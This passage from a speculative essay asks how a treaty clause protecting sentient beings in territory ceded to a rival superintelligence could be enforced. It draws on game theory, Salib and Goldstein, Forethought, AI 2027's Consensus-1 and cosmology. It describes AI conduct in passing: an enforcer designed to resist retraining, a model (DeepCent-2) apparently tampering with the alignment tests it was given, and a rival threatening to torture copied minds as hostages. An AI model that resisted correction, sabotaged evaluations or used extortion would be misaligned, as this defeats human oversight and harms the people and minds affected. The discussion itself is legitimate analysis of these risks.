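Detecting a breach helps only if it leads to a response. The rival has to expect to lose more than it gains by breaking a protective clause, and the ceding side needs a response that it is able and willing to use. Courts and police enforce agreements between neighbours, but two superintelligences would have no higher authority to appeal to.

### Why would the rival keep its promise?

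A promise is hard to rely on when the party that made it would gain by breaking it. Political scientists call this the commitment problem. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026), a law review article, models it for humans and AIs with conflicting goals. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000 units of value. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with less than if neither had. A contract not to attack would not help, because the winner could destroy the court meant to enforce it.

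The same problem can undo a division of resources. In Salib and Goldstein's example, war would destroy 20 percent of everything and each side has an even chance of winning, so each would rather take half than fight for an expected 40 percent. But suppose the rival grows after signing until it has an 80 percent chance of winning. It can then expect 64 percent from a war, so half is no longer enough. If the ceding side foresees this, it knows it will eventually have to settle for 36 percent at most, less than the 40 percent it could expect by fighting at once. It may therefore start a war now because it fears a future breach, even if neither side has broken the terms.

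The rival is more likely to break a protective clause than a border agreement. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could not keep the peace by granting AIs basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted, because the AIs would not believe them. The better humans treat the AIs, the less they get out of them, so the AIs would expect humans to withdraw the protections once they became too burdensome. In ceded territory, the rival would be in the humans' position. Treating its workers well might take resources and would not directly benefit it. If it grew stronger and wanted more than the settlement allowed, it could start by ignoring the clause, since it could do that without crossing the border.

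Salib and Goldstein's remedy is repeated trade. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 exchanges each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won in a surprise attack, and the trade can continue. They cite evidence that this works among people. There is less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Trade does not guarantee peace, because a side that expects an attack still does best to attack first.

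The remedy also fails against an AI so powerful that humans have nothing to sell it and no way to hurt it. Two superintelligences might avoid this problem, because each could offer the other research and designs, and each could do the other serious damage. But trade protects the beings inside the territory only if the ceding side would stop trading when the rival mistreated them. The threat to stop can work only if the trade is worth more to the rival each year than it would save by ignoring the clause. Even then, the ceding side would lose its own profits by stopping, and the rival might bet that it would keep trading, as governments often do when a cruel regime sells them oil.

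### Which mechanisms would protect anyone inside?

Forethought considers several methods great powers could use to hold each other to a deal about resources, and suggests that these could be combined. Its main example is the United States and China, so applying the methods to two superintelligences extends its argument. All of the methods are designed to protect the parties' shares.

In the simplest arrangement, the two sides grow in step, and each retaliates if the other grows too fast. This works only if each side can see what the other has, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about the future to give up a quick gain. The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union worked roughly like this. One of them, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, limited defences so that both countries stayed vulnerable and neither was tempted to strike. Forethought worries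 that one side could secretly build up whatever technology would let it pull far ahead.

Growing in step would do little directly for the rival's workers. Their suffering would not upset the balance of power, so the agreement would give nobody a reason to respond. But the balance would keep the ceding side strong enough to punish the rival, which most other responses depend on. It would also allow small penalties. If the two sides were settling new stars at an agreed rate, the ceding side could answer a breach by taking a few of the stars due to go to the rival next. Mutual vulnerability is less useful, because the hardware the rival left exposed to attack might be running the minds the ceding side wanted to protect.

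Renegotiating about every 20 years would give the ceding side regular chances to fix a clause the rival had found a way around. But the inhabitants would not take part in those talks, and the ceding side might trade away their protection for something it wanted more. A fixed end date also weakens the clause as the date approaches, because a rival that cheats in the nineteenth year has only one year of cooperation left to lose.

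The two sides could also commit in advance to penalties for breaking the deal. Forethought imagines AI systems programmed to retaliate even when retaliation no longer serves the side that built them, like the Soviet "Dead Hand", which could launch nuclear missiles after the country's leaders were dead. An AI could be less crude, answering a small breach with a small penalty. Each side could install systems in its own territory that would damage its own assets if it broke the deal.

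This is the most promising of these ideas for the beings inside, because the system would already be there. Each datacentre could contain a device that stopped a program as soon as a forbidden state appeared, without waiting for anyone across the border to notice. Forethought points out that the other side would still have to verify that the device did what its owner claimed. That might be easier than inspecting the workers, because the device could keep one design for centuries while the workers kept changing. The rival could also add a dislike of suffering to its own goals, and a slight dislike would be enough if pain were only slightly useful to it. But the ceding side would have to confirm that the change was real, and the rival might be better at hiding things than the ceding side.

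The last approach is for the two sides to build something together. Forethought describes an impartial, AI-controlled army strong enough to deter either side from breaking the deal. Human powers have never managed this, partly because whoever captured such an army would control everyone. An army of machines might be harder to capture if both sides designed its motives and could check them. A milder version is for the two sides to merge some of their functions, as European Union countries did with trade policy and some did with currency. If both superintelligences got their chips from one shared factory, the ceding side could block deliveries after a breach. But it would also be helping to make the chips on which the rival's workers suffered, which would increase its share of the responsibility.

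Forethought is unsure whether a deal with such high stakes could hold but is more hopeful than not. That hope concerns only the division of resources, which the rival could respect indefinitely while constantly breaking the clause that protects sentient beings in its territory.

### Consensus-1

Both of the AI Futures Project's scenarios rely on Consensus-1, an AI that the parties design together and give the power to enforce their treaty.

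In *AI 2027*, the two superintelligences do not trust each other at all, and both know it. They design Consensus-1 to put enforcing the treaty above any later order, and to keep doing so despite any attempt to retrain it. They then design tamper-evident chips that can run only treaty-compliant AIs. The United States and China convert their chip factories and gradually replace the hardware in their datacentres, so that both finish at about the same time and neither can gain by backing out halfway. They can replace the most important chips first, which discourages an early betrayal.

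Once a large majority of the chips on each side run the new system, a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to fight and defeat its own machines, so nobody has to find every old chip.

Replacing the chips takes several months in *AI 2027* and most of a year in the 2026 scenario, where the world has fewer robots and factories. Until the new chips are ready, governments in that scenario switch off about 90 percent of the world's AI computing and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips. Intelligence agencies hunt for hidden hardware and hope to keep it below 5 percent of the total. The economy is in disarray for months, and the deal could collapse at any time.

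To police suffering, Consensus-1 would need a rule to apply. *AI 2027* lists welfare standards for digital minds among the questions society must decide collectively, but its treaty does not set any. The parties would have to agree on a definition of severe suffering or a list of approved designs before they built Consensus-1.

It would also have to cover much more of the hardware. If the enforcer controlled 95 percent of the rival's chips, the other 5 percent could not win a war. But in a territory with room for a trillion minds, that 5 percent could hold 50 billion. The enforcer would have to control nearly every chip, as well as every factory that could make more. The rival would want to run its own programs, so the chips would have to accept any program the enforcer had approved and reject the rest.

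The enforcer would also need different powers. Consensus-1 can prevent an invasion by refusing to take part and fighting back, but helping a digital worker in pain would require someone to pause the program, save its memory and restart it under better conditions. Humans might need food, a doctor or a way across the border. An enforcer that provided all this would resemble a police force and a social service with access to every building. The rival would probably demand that the enforcer have the same powers in the ceding side's territory, where it might intervene on chicken farms first.

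Finally, the parties could agree to change the treaty. If they could release the enforcer from the protective clause, the rival could escape the clause by bargaining with the enforcer or threatening it. The inhabitants could have a veto over changes, as the Åland Islands' assembly does, but the rival could create new inhabitants who would vote as it wished. It might be safer to give the veto to an independent guardian appointed by the enforcer.

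Even with these additions, the design could fail. In the 2026 scenario, the AIs that build Consensus-1 are fairly but not entirely certain that it has the goals they intended. One side might lose a few stars through a small mistake about the border, but a small mistake about suffering could leave trillions of minds unprotected. The ceding side could not correct it, because the enforcer would resist retraining by either party. If the designers left a way to correct mistakes, the rival might use it to disable the clause.

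The rival could also sabotage the joint design. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the Americans offer China tests before the deal that should reveal whether China's AI, DeepCent-2, is misaligned. The Chinese have older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suspect that it interfered, because it had been in charge of security in the datacentres where the tests ran. A rival that understands minds better than the ceding side does might similarly leave a gap in the enforcer's definition of suffering that the ceding side would not notice for centuries.

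An enforcer strong enough to overrule two superintelligences could also take control of them. If its goals were wrong, nobody could stop it, and the people on the ceding side would be no safer than those they had left behind. A weaker enforcer would be less dangerous, but a rival that kept growing might eventually be able to ignore it.

### Punishing the rival without hurting its victims

If there were no enforcer in the territory, the ceding side would have to punish a breach itself. Most treaties rely on the injured party to retaliate, but here the victims are not party to the treaty and have no army or trade to retaliate with. The breach may not have harmed the ceding side at all, so by retaliating it would be risking its own people to protect strangers.

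The rival would have reason to doubt that the ceding side would risk war over the clause. The ceding side showed by signing that it preferred peace to war, and the territory it gave up has since made the rival stronger. Its threat of war would therefore be less believable after the settlement. Automatic retaliation would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then start the war that the settlement was meant to prevent.

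Threatening to destroy the rival could also fail, because a rival that expected the ceding side to destroy it sooner or later would have no reason to treat anyone well in the meantime. Similarly, Salib and Goldstein note that legal penalties would not deter an AI that already expected humans to shut it down, because the penalties could not make its prospects any worse. The ceding side would do better with limited penalties that ended when the rival complied again.

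War would also kill many of the beings it was meant to save. Humans in the territory might depend on the same power stations as the rival's factories. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, since the loss would hurt AIs more than humans. This might work for a territory inhabited by people and animals, but it would be much less suitable where the victims were digital minds, which would need the chips to stay alive.

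Cutting the power might be gentler than bombing. A digital mind whose memory survived could start again later if someone recovered the hardware. Otherwise, switching it off would kill it. That might be better than leaving it in agony forever, but the ceding side would be deciding this for billions of beings it could not ask. The suffering minds might also share their datacentre with others. If one mind in a thousand was in agony and the rest lived well, switching everything off would kill 999 contented minds for each one whose agony it ended.

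Economic penalties carry less risk, but the rival would decide who bore the loss. If the ceding side stopped fuel deliveries, the rival could turn off the heating in people's homes and keep its laboratories running. A penalty should therefore take something the inhabitants do not use, such as stars promised to the rival that it has not yet settled.

Those stars could serve as a deposit. Suppose that breaking the clause saves the rival a fraction *c* of the value of its territory, and that there is a probability *q* that someone discovers the breach and the rival loses its deposit. The deposit then has to be worth more than

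*c* / *q*

of the territory's value. If the clause costs the rival 2 percent and the chance of discovery is 10 percent, a deposit worth 20 percent of the territory would be enough. If the chance of discovery is 1 percent, the deposit would have to be worth twice as much as the territory itself. Better inspection is therefore a substitute for harsher punishment, and a deposit cannot make up for very poor inspection.

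An independent party would be a better holder of the deposit than the ceding side. The ceding side would profit from every accusation, so the rival would expect false ones. The holder should confiscate the deposit a small part at a time, because once the rival had lost all of it, the threat of confiscation would no longer deter further violations.

The rival could respond to any of these penalties by taking hostages. It might threaten to torture a million people for every star the ceding side withheld. If it didn't already have a million people, it could create them within hours by copying one mind.

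The ceding side could adopt a policy of never giving in to threats against hostages. If the rival believed this, hurting the hostages would gain it nothing and waste some of its resources. But the rival might test the policy once, and the ceding side would then have to let real victims suffer to protect people the rival might otherwise threaten later. A superintelligence might keep to the policy more reliably than a human government, though one that shared human values would have the same reasons to break it.

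The policy would also need to distinguish trade from extortion. Giving the rival a painless design for its workers would be a reasonable trade if the rival was already using pain for its own purposes, but it would be giving in to extortion if the rival had started using pain only to obtain the design. To tell the difference, the ceding side would have to know why the rival had built its workers as it did, and the rival's own account would not be reliable.

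### Distance

In space, any response from outside would also be slow. If the rival broke the clause at a star 4 light-years from the border, roughly the distance from the Sun to its nearest neighbour, the ceding side would see it four years later. A response travelling at the speed of light would arrive four years after that, eight years after the breach. Ships moving at half the speed of light would arrive after twelve. Across 25,000 light-years, about the distance from Earth to the centre of the galaxy, the delay would be at least 50,000 years, roughly ten times as long as writing has existed. For a mind running a thousand times faster than a human brain, the eight-year delay would be like 8,000 years, and the 50,000-year delay like 50 million.

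The earliest victims could hope only that the prospect of punishment had deterred the rival. But delay weakens deterrence as well. Suppose again that a breach saves the rival *b* a year and that the ceding side responds by ending trade worth *t* a year, but that this penalty takes *D* years to arrive. If the rival discounts the future at a rate of *r* a year, it does better to comply only if

*b* < *t* × e^(−*rD*).

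At a discount rate of 1 percent a year and a delay of eight years, the penalty deters any breach that saves the rival less than 92 percent of what the trade is worth. At the same rate and a delay of 50,000 years, it deters almost nothing. If the rival's discount rate is only a thousandth of a percent a year, the figure for 50,000 years rises to 61 percent. Enforcement over such distances would depend on how patient the rival was. A superintelligence that wanted to do research forever, like DeepCent-2, might be patient enough. Trade across the galaxy would probably consist of information, which such a rival might value more than anything else.

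At larger distances, the expansion of the universe prevents any contact. Distant galaxies are moving apart at an accelerating rate, so light leaving one of them today may never reach another. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the limit of what we can still affect at 16.5 billion light-years. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies, and about three of them pass out of reach every year. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed this limit. We see them as they were billions of years ago, and the light leaving them now will never reach us.

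Even at the speed of light, a round trip could reach only half as far as a one-way trip, and so only an eighth of the volume. The ceding side could send something further, but it would never learn whether that had worked.

The physicist S. Jay Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates how much of a spreading civilisation could stay in touch with its home galaxy. If settlers advance at more than about 26 percent of the speed of light, most of the territory they eventually reach can never send a single message home. For settlers moving at nearly the speed of light, the figure is seven eighths. To answer a breach, the ceding side would have to receive a signal and send something back. Olson's formula for the share of the final territory where a new colony could signal home and get a reply is

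1 / (1 + 2*v*)^3,

where *v* is the speed of settlement as a fraction of the speed of light. The share is 36 percent when *v* is 0.2, 12.5 percent when *v* is 0.5, and less than 4 percent as *v* approaches 1. If the reply has to be a ship that travels no faster than the settlers did, the same reasoning gives 1 / (2 + *v*)^3, which is below an eighth at every speed. Both formulas also assume that the breach happens on the day the colony is founded. If the rival behaves well for a few billion years first, even less of its territory is within reach.

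These figures assume that the ceding side stays at home. It could instead settle alongside the rival, with the two sides splitting each group of galaxies held together by gravity rather than taking half the sky each. Galaxies in such a group do not drift apart, so they can stay in contact indefinitely, and the ceding side would always have galaxies close enough to the rival's to see a breach. But this would also create many more borders to fight over. And if Millidge is right that a defender has the advantage in a war between galaxies, the ceding side might see the suffering without being able to stop it.

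Even communication is limited between galaxy groups. Olson gives NGC 300, about 6 million light-years away, as the nearest large galaxy outside our own group. Someone there and someone in the Milky Way could take turns sending messages only about 2,770 times before the expansion of the universe permanently cut off contact.

Ord calculates that waiting a million years before setting out would put only about 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies out of reach, and waiting 100 million years about 2 percent. The ceding side could therefore hand over distant territory in instalments, spread over thousands or even millions of years, without depriving the rival of much. A rival that objected to even a thousand years of probation might be very impatient or planning to misbehave, but it might also fear, with some reason, that the ceding side would never hand over the rest.

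Ord estimates that after about 150 billion years, each group of galaxies will be cut off from the others. He expects that most of the possible computing and most of the possible lives would come after that point, because the isolated groups would have so much more time. If the rival held whole groups, most of the beings in its territory might live when nobody outside could help them or even find out that they existed.

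Only an enforcer that travelled with the rival could protect sentient beings in the ceded territory. The rival's ships would have to carry a copy to every galaxy they settled, and each copy would have to work for trillions of years without outside correction. The enforcer might also outlast the ruler that had agreed to it. Ord warns that a civilisation's values could drift over such periods until something very different had replaced it, and the rival's distant colonies might come to see the agreement as someone else's promise. The ceding side could avoid relying on the enforcer by refusing to cede any galaxy group in which it had no galaxies of its own, but it would then need enough ships to settle every group the rival wanted.

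All of this depends on the expansion of the universe continuing to accelerate. The standard model of cosmology predicts that it will, but Ord says this is not settled. If the acceleration stopped for good, every galaxy might eventually be reachable, though a response could still take billions of years to arrive.
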